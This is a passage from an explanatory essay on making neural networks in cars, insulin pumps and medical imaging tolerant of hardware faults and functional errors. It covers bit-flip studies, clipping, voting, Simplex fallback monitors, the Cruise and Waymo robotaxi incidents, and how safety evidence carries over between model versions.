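The 2019 paper also runs several copies of the network and takes the median of their outputs. If each copy is right more often than not, the probability of a wrong median falls exponentially with the number of copies. For a network that reads digits, the method required 20 copies to keep the added loss below 0.009 with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

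The approximation requires a smooth activation function, so it fails for ReLU, which many vision networks use. ReLU sets negative numbers to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The approximation also requires failures to be independent, but a broken power supply would stop all 20 copies at once.

### Bit flips in driving software

Engineers use fault injection to find out how hardware faults affect a real model. They flip bits in a running copy and compare its output with that of an undamaged copy.

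In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) tested how bit flips affect a network of 31 million parameters that assigns every pixel of a driving scene to a class. They built one version with ReLU and two with activation functions whose output stays between 0 and 1, the sigmoid and the hard sigmoid, which approximates the sigmoid with straight lines and is easier to compute. They also pruned each network, removing the less important parts, and then converted the pruned networks to 8-bit weights. They flipped one bit at a time, about 1,500 times per layer, and counted the pixels whose class changed.

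| Activation function | Full network, 32-bit | Pruned, 32-bit | Pruned, 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (unbounded) | 4.21% | 6.16% | 0.76% |
| Sigmoid (0 to 1) | 2.55% | 2.87% | 0.14% |
| Hard sigmoid (0 to 1) | 2.30% | 3.36% | 0.24% |

The damage behind these averages was very uneven, with most flips changing almost nothing and a few changing large parts of the image. In the full ReLU network, flipping the highest exponent bit changed 35% of the pixels on average, compared with 15% to 18% in the two bounded networks. Flipping that bit in the last layer could make the network assign every pixel to one class, or never use a class again.

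The results agree with the theory on several points. Bounded outputs limited the damage, and pruning, which removes over-provisioning, made the average flip more harmful. But pruning also leaves fewer bits for radiation to hit. The pruned ReLU network had only about 1% of the original parameters, so it may well suffer less damage in total. Storing the weights in 8 bits helped because a flip cannot push them outside a narrow range. This left the 32-bit biases (constants added to the network's sums) as the only sensitive parameters.

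The more robust bounded networks needed 1,000 passes through the training data instead of 200, and they were slightly less accurate. The sigmoid version was impractical on the chip the team used, where it processed 0.59 images a second, compared with 22.68 for ReLU and 19.83 for the hard sigmoid.

In this network the last layer was sensitive too, not just the first, because shortcuts carry signals from the early layers directly to the late ones. Fep doesn't cover such shortcuts because it assumes that each layer feeds only the next.

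*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how bit flips in a neural network affect the whole car. The researchers connected openpilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system, to a driving simulator. Each run started at 35 mph, 50 m behind another car, and lasted up to a minute. The researchers flipped two bits in the model's weights and let the damaged model continue to drive.

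Faults in two randomly chosen weights had almost no effect on the car's driving. It left its lane in 1% of runs, the same rate as without any fault, and never crashed. Searching for the most harmful bits and flipping them at the most dangerous moment made the car crash in 85.5% of 400 runs. In a smaller test on a later version of openpilot with a different design, the worst flips caused a forward collision in 27.5% of runs.

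The gap resembles the one between the average-case and worst-case theorems, but the experiment probably exaggerates it. The random flips changed only the signs of weights, so they never produced an enormous number. No crashes in 400 runs is also compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.7%, and openpilot's model has more than 53 billion possible pairs of flipped bits. The random result is still more relevant to accidental faults, and the worst case matters mainly when someone damages the memory on purpose.

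Both experiments flipped bits in a model's numbers, so they did not test faults in the circuits that control the order of the calculations. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, a 2026 study of a commercial accelerator, adds that fault rates from reprogrammable test chips do not carry over directly to finished chips made for running networks. Neither experiment involved a medical model, so these percentages cannot be assumed to hold for an insulin pump.

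### Clipping

The simplest protection is to limit how large a neuron's output can be. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) did this with Ranger, described in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. They ran the trained network on a fifth of its training data, recorded the largest value in each activation layer, and added a step that reduces any larger value to that maximum. This step leaves the weights unchanged, so the network isn't retrained.

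The theorem for Byzantine neurons assumes that each neuron's output is bounded by a constant C. ReLU has no upper bound, but clipping adds one. If the largest normal value in a layer is 10, clipping at 10 makes C equal to 10. A faulty value is still wrong after clipping, but it is no longer large enough to outweigh the others.

In six networks that classify images, a random bit flip during a calculation changed the answer in 14.92% of cases without Ranger and in 0.44% with it. In two networks that steer a car, Ranger reduced the rate of serious steering errors from 23.76% to 2.49%. In one example, a flip changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger's clipping brought it back to 156.91°. Ranger added about 0.5% to the amount of computation and did not reduce accuracy.

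The test was quite favourable to clipping. Chen and colleagues used only 10 inputs per network, allowed one fault per run and assumed that other hardware already protected the memory. They also left out the last layer, where clipping does not help. Even so, 2.49% is a high rate for a car. They cite the ISO 26262 limit of 10 failures in a billion hours. If such a flip happened once every 10,000 hours, the clipped networks would produce about 2,500 serious steering errors in a billion hours. Not every such error would be dangerous, since the next camera image may correct it, but clipping is not enough by itself.

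Clipping adds little when a network already keeps its values within narrow limits. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that Ranger, a clipping method, made no difference against deliberate attacks on six 8-bit networks, which already clip their values.

Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, argue that clipping mainly protects classifiers, because a classifier only needs the right class to have the highest score. A model that outputs a quantity, such as a steering angle or a glucose level, depends on the exact size of its internal signals. The steering results suggest that this argument is too general. Ranger reduced the errors of one steering model from 24.98% to 0.49%, although the other improved only from 20.42% to 7.35%. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker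 result to how that model calculates its output angle, so the benefit seems to depend on the model's design.

### Protected memory and voting

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The common type can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect, but not correct, two. The correction works on any kind of data and restores the exact weight, so the model's accuracy does not change. When the memory detects a double flip, the computer has to fetch a clean copy of the weights, and the car needs a way to keep driving in the meantime. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips for their experiment because this type of memory can't correct them.

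Many cheap parts, including those in some small satellites, have no such memory. Ma and Bloom propose a software repair for these parts. They train the network so that each row of weights closely follows a pattern built from up to 32 fixed wave shapes. While the network runs, the software compares the weights with the pattern, picks out those that deviate sharply and recalculates them from the undamaged ones. The repair uses no new data and involves no further training, so it does not count as retraining.

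In simulations on six prediction tasks, the repair let a device run longer before reloading its weights. If the user accepted a 5% increase in error, the median gain was a factor of 2.04, compared with 1.62 for error-correcting memory. For a 50% increase, the factors were 1.96 and 1.07. About a third of the simulated particle strikes flipped several neighbouring bits, which is hard on memory that can correct only one. Error-correcting memory should do better when multiple flips are less common.

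Voting is another remedy, but it takes more memory. The chip stores each weight three times and uses the value that at least two copies share. If one copy changes from 0.5 to 10³⁸, the chip still uses 0.5. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is about 3 in a million. One particle can hit several neighbouring memory cells, so engineers should keep the copies apart.

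Tripling everything, including the circuits that do the arithmetic, takes more than three times the chip area and power. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) describes a scheme that uses less of both by tripling only the critical weights. Those weights are hard to find. Ma and Bloom cite evidence that, in low-precision networks for small devices, flipping a higher bit is often no worse than flipping a lower one, because later layers can mask the larger change. Engineers therefore need to measure the effect of flips in their particular network instead of just protecting the highest bits.

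### Training with simulated faults

Makers can also prepare a network for damage before they sell it. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not depend on any one of them. In the digit experiments by El Mhamdi and colleagues, the networks trained with dropout could tolerate three crashed neurons at an average error of 0.15, but a network trained without it could not.

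Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) flipped random bits while training two image classifiers that used mostly 8-bit numbers (*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*). With a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy, the smaller network could withstand over 50% more flips than with ordinary training, and the larger one three times as many. Without faults, both were as accurate as ordinarily trained networks.

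But the team trained with the same number of flips it later used in the test. Manufacturers cannot know in advance how many faults a device will meet, so the benefit may be smaller in actual use. Ma and Bloom deliberately trained with different faults from those in their tests, and they estimate that the mismatch made a difference of only about 3%.

Training with faults is less effective against the largest errors. Flips in the 32-bit parts of the network made training unstable, so Vinck and colleagues left them out and assumed that the hardware would protect those parts. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes a fault-tolerant chip for satellites, likewise notes that better training cannot fully compensate for flips in the high-order bits. Training with faults therefore works best alongside other protection, such as clipping or protected memory, which can remove the few enormous errors and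 leave many small ones that the trained network can absorb.

### Retraining each damaged chip

Retraining is more attractive when part of a chip is permanently broken. In chips that store weights as electrical resistances, a cell can become stuck at one value, and reloading the correct weight does not change it. *AFarePart* (2025), which studies how to divide a network among several chips, excludes permanent defects because handling them requires changing the system's structure.

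Mizrahi and colleagues simulated a magnetic device whose neural network could keep learning after losing up to 80% of its neurons. Even before relearning, the damaged network's error was less than half that of an untrained network. Relearning then made the best possible use of the remaining neurons, which no fixed set of weights can do for every pattern of damage.

Each chip has its own pattern of dead cells, so a maker that retrained 10,000 damaged devices would have 10,000 different sets of weights to test. The maker could retrain in the factory for defects found before sale, without any learning in operation, but a cell that failed later would require another round of training and testing. With clipping, voting or training against simulated faults, all the devices share one set of weights, and a new defect does not create a new version of the model.

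### Deep networks and wrong functions

For many deep networks, the worst-case theorem is correct but gives a limit too large to be useful. In the two-layer example, the second layer multiplied the error by up to 2.5. With ten such layers, the Fep limit on the output error from a crash in the first layer would be 2.5⁹ × 0.01, or about 38. But the last layer has 100 neurons with output weights of at most 0.01, so the output can't move by more than 1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such bounds usually grow exponentially with depth.

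For a large vision model, the evidence for fault tolerance must therefore come mainly from fault injection and the known properties of the hardware. The theorems still help explain why large weights, steep activation functions and unbounded outputs are dangerous. They can also give a real guarantee for a small, shallow network, such as a simple controller, if its designers can measure ε′ properly.

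None of these methods helps with a functional insufficiency, where the trained function itself is wrong. Error-correcting memory would preserve the robotaxi's weights, but the model would still classify the closed ramp as open, and so would all three copies in a voting system. In El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's terms, the intact network's error at the ramp is already larger than ε, which leaves no margin for failed neurons.

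## Detecting a failure and falling back

A robotaxi can misread a closed ramp even when its memory is intact, and nobody can repair the trained function on the spot. Engineers protect the car by adding a simpler backup controller and a monitor that switches to the backup when it detects danger. This works for both broken parts and functional insufficiencies, because the monitor does not need to identify the cause of the danger.

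### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Aerospace engineers use the same pattern in aircraft and spacecraft and call it run-time assurance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the design works. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, although nobody has shown that it is safe. A safety monitor switches to a much simpler, safe controller when necessary.

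The safe controller has a narrower job than the learned controller, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to the design. For example, an emergency braking program only has to stop the car, which makes it simple enough for engineers to verify. A second copy of the network would be a poor backup because it would make the same mistakes, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use different algorithms or different sensors.

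The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Engineers first work out the region of attraction, the set of states (positions, angles and speeds) from which the safe controller is certain to bring the machine back to normal. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule in one line, which in words is:

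command = the learned controller's command, if the state it leads to in the next time step is safe; otherwise the backup's command

Nesti and colleagues tested the pattern on a pole balanced at the end of a rotating arm, with a small neural network as the main controller. They described the region by an index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the region's edge. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and switched to the safe controller when the index reached 1 or the network's commands arrived late. It switched back only when the index fell below 0.1, which stopped the two controllers from alternating rapidly. After a hard push, the network drove the pole towards a fall, the safe controller caught it, and the network then resumed control.

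The team left out the prediction of the next state, because the computer had too little time and the region was a cautious underestimate. This caused no problems in their experiments, but they advise other designers to allow for it. They also looked for states that the index wrongly counted as safe, the most dangerous kind of error. They found none when they varied the model's parameters by 5%, though they concede that such sampling can't guarantee that none exist.

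The switching decision can be very fast. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) report in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that Simplex kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards an obstacle. The backup brakes at b, after a delay of τ before the brakes take hold, so it needs this distance to stop:

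stopping distance = vτ + v²/2b

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car needs 4 + 40 = 44 m to stop. But the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the learned controller could accelerate at, say, 3 m/s². The car would then cover 2.0 m and reach 20.3 m/s, and the backup would need another 45.3 m to stop it. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup as soon as the obstacle is within 47.3 m.

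A monitor that checked only the current state would not intervene until the obstacle was 44 m away. With the obstacle 44.5 m away, it would let the learned controller accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the car would have 42.5 m left but need 45.3 m to stop, and it would hit the obstacle at about 19 km/h.

The guarantee also depends on how hard engineers assume the car can brake. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², a monitor that takes over at 47.3 m lets the car hit the obstacle at about 43 km/h. If engineers always assumed 3 m/s², the backup would start braking 75 m from every obstacle, even on a dry road. Jäger and colleagues note that the certified region limits the learned controller's freedom. They therefore calculate the region while the robot is moving, to suit its current circumstances.

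For machines without such a simple formula, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a monitor that simulates what the backup would do. Every simulated state must be safe, and the last must belong to a set of states in which the backup can keep the machine indefinitely. For a car, these are usually states in which it is standing still. The simulation can check whether the car would stop, but the designers assume beforehand that a stopped car is safe.

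The rule also needs the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes only from a learned camera model and the model misses the obstacle, the monitor will never intervene. In a second experiment, with a small rover in a corridor, Nesti and colleagues gave the monitor its own distance measurements from a laser scanner (lidar) and ran the monitor in a part of the computer isolated from the neural network.

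### What monitors check

Monitors can apply physical limits without identifying what has gone wrong. The Omnipod 5, an automated insulin pump worn on the body, always pauses insulin when the glucose reading is below 60 mg/dL, according to the chapter *About Automated Mode* in its user guide. It also sounds an alarm if it has paused insulin or delivered the maximum for too long, because either may mean that the readings are wrong.

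Comparing two sensors can reveal a reading that is plausible but false. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, a trial in children and adolescents, had participants check the sensor against a drop of blood before breakfast and dinner, and recalibrate it if the two readings differed by more than 54 mg/dL. With two checks a day, a bad sensor could still give the pump false readings for many hours. A disagreement between two readings also doesn't show which is wrong, so engineers sometimes use three sensors and take a majority vote.

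Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and rejects those whose score passes a threshold. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of software for retinal photographs that may receive a picture of the outside of the eye or even a chest X-ray by mistake.

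*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports testing a detector on 50 brain scans, which it should accept, and 50 other images, including photographs and X-rays, which it should reject. The detector was right 99% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 2%, meaning it wrongly rejected one brain scan and caught all 50 other images. With so few images, the true miss rate could still be about 6%. The other images were also easy to detect, as the paper acknowledges, because the test left out brain CT scans and damaged MRI images, which look much more like valid brain scans.

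Even a 2% false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 10 scans in 10,000 are unfamiliar, a detector with that rate that catches all 10 also rejects about 200 good scans. Staff who find that 20 of every 21 alarms are false may well stop taking them seriously.

Researchers often compare detectors by setting the threshold to catch 95% of abnormal inputs and measuring what percentage of normal inputs the detector rejects. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains that a useless detector scores about 95% on this measure, because it rejects normal and abnormal inputs equally often. The brain-scan paper leaves this measurement for future work, so its 2% is not directly comparable with these scores.

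In driving, a monitor can also check predictions against what happens next. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes one that tracks the errors in a car's predictions of how other road users will move. Because it doesn't rely on the model's confidence, it can detect when the model is confidently wrong. But it can do so only after errors appear, and a stricter limit on false alarms means a longer delay, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 20 m every second.

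### Pumps, clinicians and parked cars

An insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor should not simply stop. The Austrian Diabetes Association's position paper *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus* explains that a continued supply of insulin reduces the risk of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires pumps of this type to keep treatment safe when they lose contact with the device that controls them, for example by returning to a safe, pre-programmed rate.

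The Omnipod 5 insulin pump falls back in stages. After 20 minutes without sensor values, the app shows that automation is limited. In this state the pump never delivers more than the basal programme, the background dose already set for manual use. After an hour it sounds an alarm and delivers insulin at a steady rate until the connection returns.

This fallback depends on the preset rate being right. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* warns that a badly set rate can leave the user with persistently high or low blood sugar after the automation fails. The problem could go unnoticed for months because the automation corrects for it while it is working. The Omnipod's staged response starts when readings are missing but not when they are wrong. The user guide warns that falsely high readings can cause an overdose, and tells users to switch to manual mode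 if they think the readings are inaccurate.

For diagnostic software, the fallback is usually a clinician. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that AI systems reading chest X-rays for lung nodules had false-positive rates of 5.8% to 27.6% before review. Review by radiologists reduced the rates to between 2.4% and 12.6%. Missed nodules are harder to catch than false positives, because the radiologist has to examine the whole image without relying on the software.

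A robotaxi's fallback is called a minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automation, and means a stable, stopped state that the car enters to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name. A car can reach this condition by stopping where it is or by pulling over first, and the choice can matter a great deal.

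### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. Koopman reconstructs the crash from reports that Cruise commissioned. The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when it was about 6.6 m away and travelling at 30 km/h. Braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. The robotaxi's collision checker predicted the impact only 0.41 seconds before contact, and the command to brake came at 0.25 seconds before contact, so in Simplex terms the switch came too late for recovery.

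The robotaxi ran over the pedestrian and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved again to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. The Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023) reported that she was critically injured.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to pull over after some collisions and stay put after others, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the crash as a case of functional insufficiency.

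The fallback went wrong because it relied on the same perception of the surroundings as the driving software. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person. A much cruder check ended the dragging. When a wheel began to slip against her body, the software detected that the car was not moving properly and slowed it to a stop. Without this check, the car might have gone on for up to 30 m.

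The car had stopped, and staying there would have been much safer than looking for a better place. Koopman concludes that after a collision, a robotaxi should wait briefly for remote staff and locate every pedestrian, including any under the car, before it moves. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car still.

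### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis had nearly the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But around 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above its usual level, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Fortune (2025) reported that some had stopped in the middle of an intersection, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

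Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. It said that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more serious effects. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as vehicles. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent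 long periods on hold.

A short wait at one dark signal may be quite safe, but one event sent many cars to the same small group of remote staff at once. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will take seven and a half minutes to be answered. Some of those cars may also be blocking others. Testing a single robotaxi would not reveal this problem, even at many dark signals.

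The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that a stopped car must meet. In his view, if a system simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it should arguably count as level 3 automation, which relies on a human to take over, instead of level 4, which does not.

Waymo has since changed its system so that staff can mark a region as blacked out. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The change makes the same jam less likely to recur, but it also removes a human check at the intersections where the company once thought one was needed.

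Neither stopping nor clearing the road is safe in every situation. Cruise's car created a danger in 2023 by moving with a pedestrian underneath, while Waymo's cars did so by standing still where an ambulance had to pass. A rule that always kept a car still after a collision would have protected the pedestrian, but could leave a car blocking a fire engine after a minor scrape.

### Confident errors and slow humans

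Critics can object that a monitor is least likely to notice the worst mistakes. A network can be very confident and wrong, particularly when somebody has tampered with its input, and a monitor that checks for uncertainty will then miss the mistake. Cruise's software did not register enough uncertainty to make it pause before pulling over.

The best reply is that a Simplex monitor doesn't have to rely on the network's confidence. In the pendulum experiment, the monitor instead checked the angles and speeds of the pole and arm, and whether the network's commands arrived on time. This answers the objection for machines whose dangers engineers can express in a few measured quantities. It is much less convincing for city driving. A monitor can enforce a stopping distance only for obstacles it detects, and Cruise's sensors did not measure whether anyone was under the car.

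The other objection is that humans take over badly. Cruise's remote staff responded quickly for humans but still too late, while Waymo's received more requests than they could answer. The radiologists in the nodule studies had time to look and knew they were supposed to check the software, yet false positives remained. Someone who has to take over suddenly after hours of uneventful operation will probably do worse.

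Designers can respond by giving people only the decisions that can wait. The insulin pump's preset rate, for example, supplies insulin through the night whether or not the alarm wakes the user. Cruise's car could also have waited for a person to decide, since it had already stopped. Waymo's cars did wait, but they blocked the road while they waited, and the staff they were waiting for were overwhelmed.

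A human fallback therefore needs enough staff for the worst day. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it has per car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire, when the mobile network may also be down. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

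## Why safety evidence belongs to one version of a model

A test in which a robotaxi coped with an earthquake would give regulators evidence about the version of the software that ran in the test. If the company retrained its model the following week, somebody would have to decide how much of the result still applied. The same decision is needed after every update, and it largely determines how often a maker can practically improve a safety-critical model.

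### What an assurance case claims

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given version of a system is safe enough for a given use. The top claim might be that version 12 of a company's driving software, in one type of car in one city, causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Engineers divide this into smaller claims, for example that the brakes stop the car within a certain distance and that the camera model recognises closed ramps. They support each claim with tests, calculations or inspections, and an assessor looks for gaps, such as an assumption nobody checked.

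Some of this evidence doesn't depend on the weights. The brakes stop the car in the same distance whatever the camera model has learned. But a detection rate for closed ramps comes from running one set of weights on a set of test images, and different weights may well give a different rate.

Even the weights don't fully identify the version. Engineers usually train a model on large computers and then convert it for a smaller chip, often by rounding its weights. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, therefore distinguishes the trained model from the inference model that runs on the final hardware. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) make it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this conversion. For example, testing the original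 32-bit model is not enough to show that the 8-bit version in the aircraft works.

### Small changes with distant effects

A programmer who adds the instruction "treat ramp 17 as closed" changes what the car does at ramp 17. The new line could have side effects, but engineers can trace which other parts of the program depend on it and test those. A trained network has no separate line for ramp 17, and most of its weights take part in the calculation for every image.

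If f(x, w) is the network's output for input x and weights w, a small change Δw moves the output by approximately

Δf(x) ≈ Σ_i (∂f/∂w_i) × Δw_i

Each derivative measures how strongly the output for that input depends on one weight. Retraining changes the weights by Δw to improve the output on the training examples, but the sum can still be nonzero for other inputs.

A toy model shows how retraining a robotaxi to detect a closed ramp could make it stop at roadworks where a lane is open. The model adds 0.4 points for a full row of cones and 0.5 for a "ramp closed" sign, and reports a closure if the total is at least 0.5. It therefore misses a ramp closed with cones alone. Retraining raises the weight for cones to 0.6, which is enough to detect that ramp. But at some roadworks, cones beside an open lane count as nine-tenths of a full row, so the score there rises from 0.36 to 0.54 and the car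 stops in moving traffic. This can happen even if the new training data included no roadworks.

Large networks have many more weights to adjust, so retraining can often fix one case without spoiling another, particularly if the engineers mix old examples with the new ones. They still have to check for new errors, which average accuracy can hide. If the old version misreads 500 of 10,000 test images and the new one misreads 400, those 400 could all be images that the old version read correctly.

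*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a related problem with DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to its requirements. They cannot trace a requirement to a particular weight in a neural network. The standard also assumes that software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The paper argues that neural networks break this assumption, which goes too far for a fixed model. Slides from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2024), describe systems that have finished learning as deterministic algorithms. But even if a model is deterministic, engineers can infer very little from its output for one input about its output for the next.

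### How much testing a claim needs

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is about e^(−np). The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a tester would have only a 5% chance of such a clean result:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

The amount of testing needed therefore depends heavily on how rare the failures have to be.

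| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Misses at most 5% of damaged spots on an aircraft | About 60 damaged spots |
| Fails in at most 1 of 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials |
| Causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Fails at most once in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

In research for EASA, the MLEAP consortium set a target like the one in the top row, aiming for 95% accuracy in software that looks for dents and lightning damage in photographs. Once the maker has labelled photographs, it can test a new version in minutes, so it hardly matters whether any evidence from the old version still applies.

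Driving is at the other extreme. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

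Injuries are more common, so evidence about them accumulates faster. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same rule requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles. But a car that causes few injuries at low speed could still be unusually deadly on a motorway, so the injury test cannot simply replace the longer test for deaths.

These calculations also require the failure rate to stay the same throughout the test. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death but installs a new version every 25 million miles. The result supports the claim that the eleven versions meet the target on average. For the newest version alone, the upper bound is 3 deaths in 25 million miles, or 12 per 100 million, which is eleven times the human rate.

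### Starting again from zero

On the strictest view, miles driven by the old version of a model are not evidence that the new version is safe. Nobody can rule out in advance that retraining has made some part of its driving worse, so the company must start counting again.

The view is logically consistent, but it penalises repairs. A company whose cars have driven 250 million miles without a failure might discover that they sometimes misread closed ramps. It could keep counting those miles as evidence only if it left the problem unfixed. A safety rule that rewards a maker for keeping a known defect is hard to defend, at least as a general policy.

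Much of an assurance case survives retraining. In a change impact analysis, engineers list everything the change could affect and repeat the corresponding work. Retraining a car's camera model affects detection rates, running times and any test of the whole car in which the model influenced the result, but it doesn't invalidate the brake tests, the map of the operational domain or the analysis of what would happen if a sensor lost power.

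The Simplex architecture can shorten this list considerably, because the proof about the backup controller still holds after the network's weights change. The maker must still check that the new network doesn't trigger the backup too often, and must retest the monitor if it takes input from the retrained model.

### Giving partial credit

Regression tests run the new version on cases that the old version handled correctly. They are good at catching known problems, but they cover only situations somebody thought to include. Engineers can also replay recordings from normal operation through both versions and compare the outputs.

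This comparison supports a simple bound. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two behave differently there. If d is the fraction of situations in which they differ, then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

If the old and new versions show no differences on n independent recordings, the rate d at which they differ is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Replaying a million recorded situations takes computing time but no new journeys, so it is probably the most useful way for a small update to inherit evidence from the previous version.

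But retraining is supposed to change something, so engineers will usually find differences between versions and have to judge which are improvements. Replay also works less well when the system's actions affect what happens next. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the recording cannot show how the driver behind would have responded. A simulator can estimate that response, but only as accurately as it models the driver.

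A Bayesian calculation can combine old and new evidence by giving the old miles a weight a between 0 and 1. With a flat prior and no failures, the upper bound becomes

3 / (a × old miles + new miles)

If the company counts half of its 250 million old miles, it needs 150 million new ones to reach the RAND target, compared with 275 million if it counts none. The fraction it counts, a, is the main input to this calculation, and no measurement determines it. The company has to judge how similar the two versions are, so the result is less precise than it looks.

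*On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that even certainty that a new version is better doesn't justify carrying over confidence from the old one. In a made-up example, the old version has a 90% chance of being flawless and a 10% chance of having a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 trials. The new version has the same chance of being flawless, but its possible fault causes only one failure in 10,000 trials.

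Both then complete 10,000 trials without failing. For the old version, the chance that a fault remains falls to about 1 in 200,000, because such a frequent fault would almost certainly have appeared. For the new version, the chance is still about 1 in 25. Although the new version is never worse than the old one, an assessor who applied the old version's figure to it would be far too confident that it has no fault.

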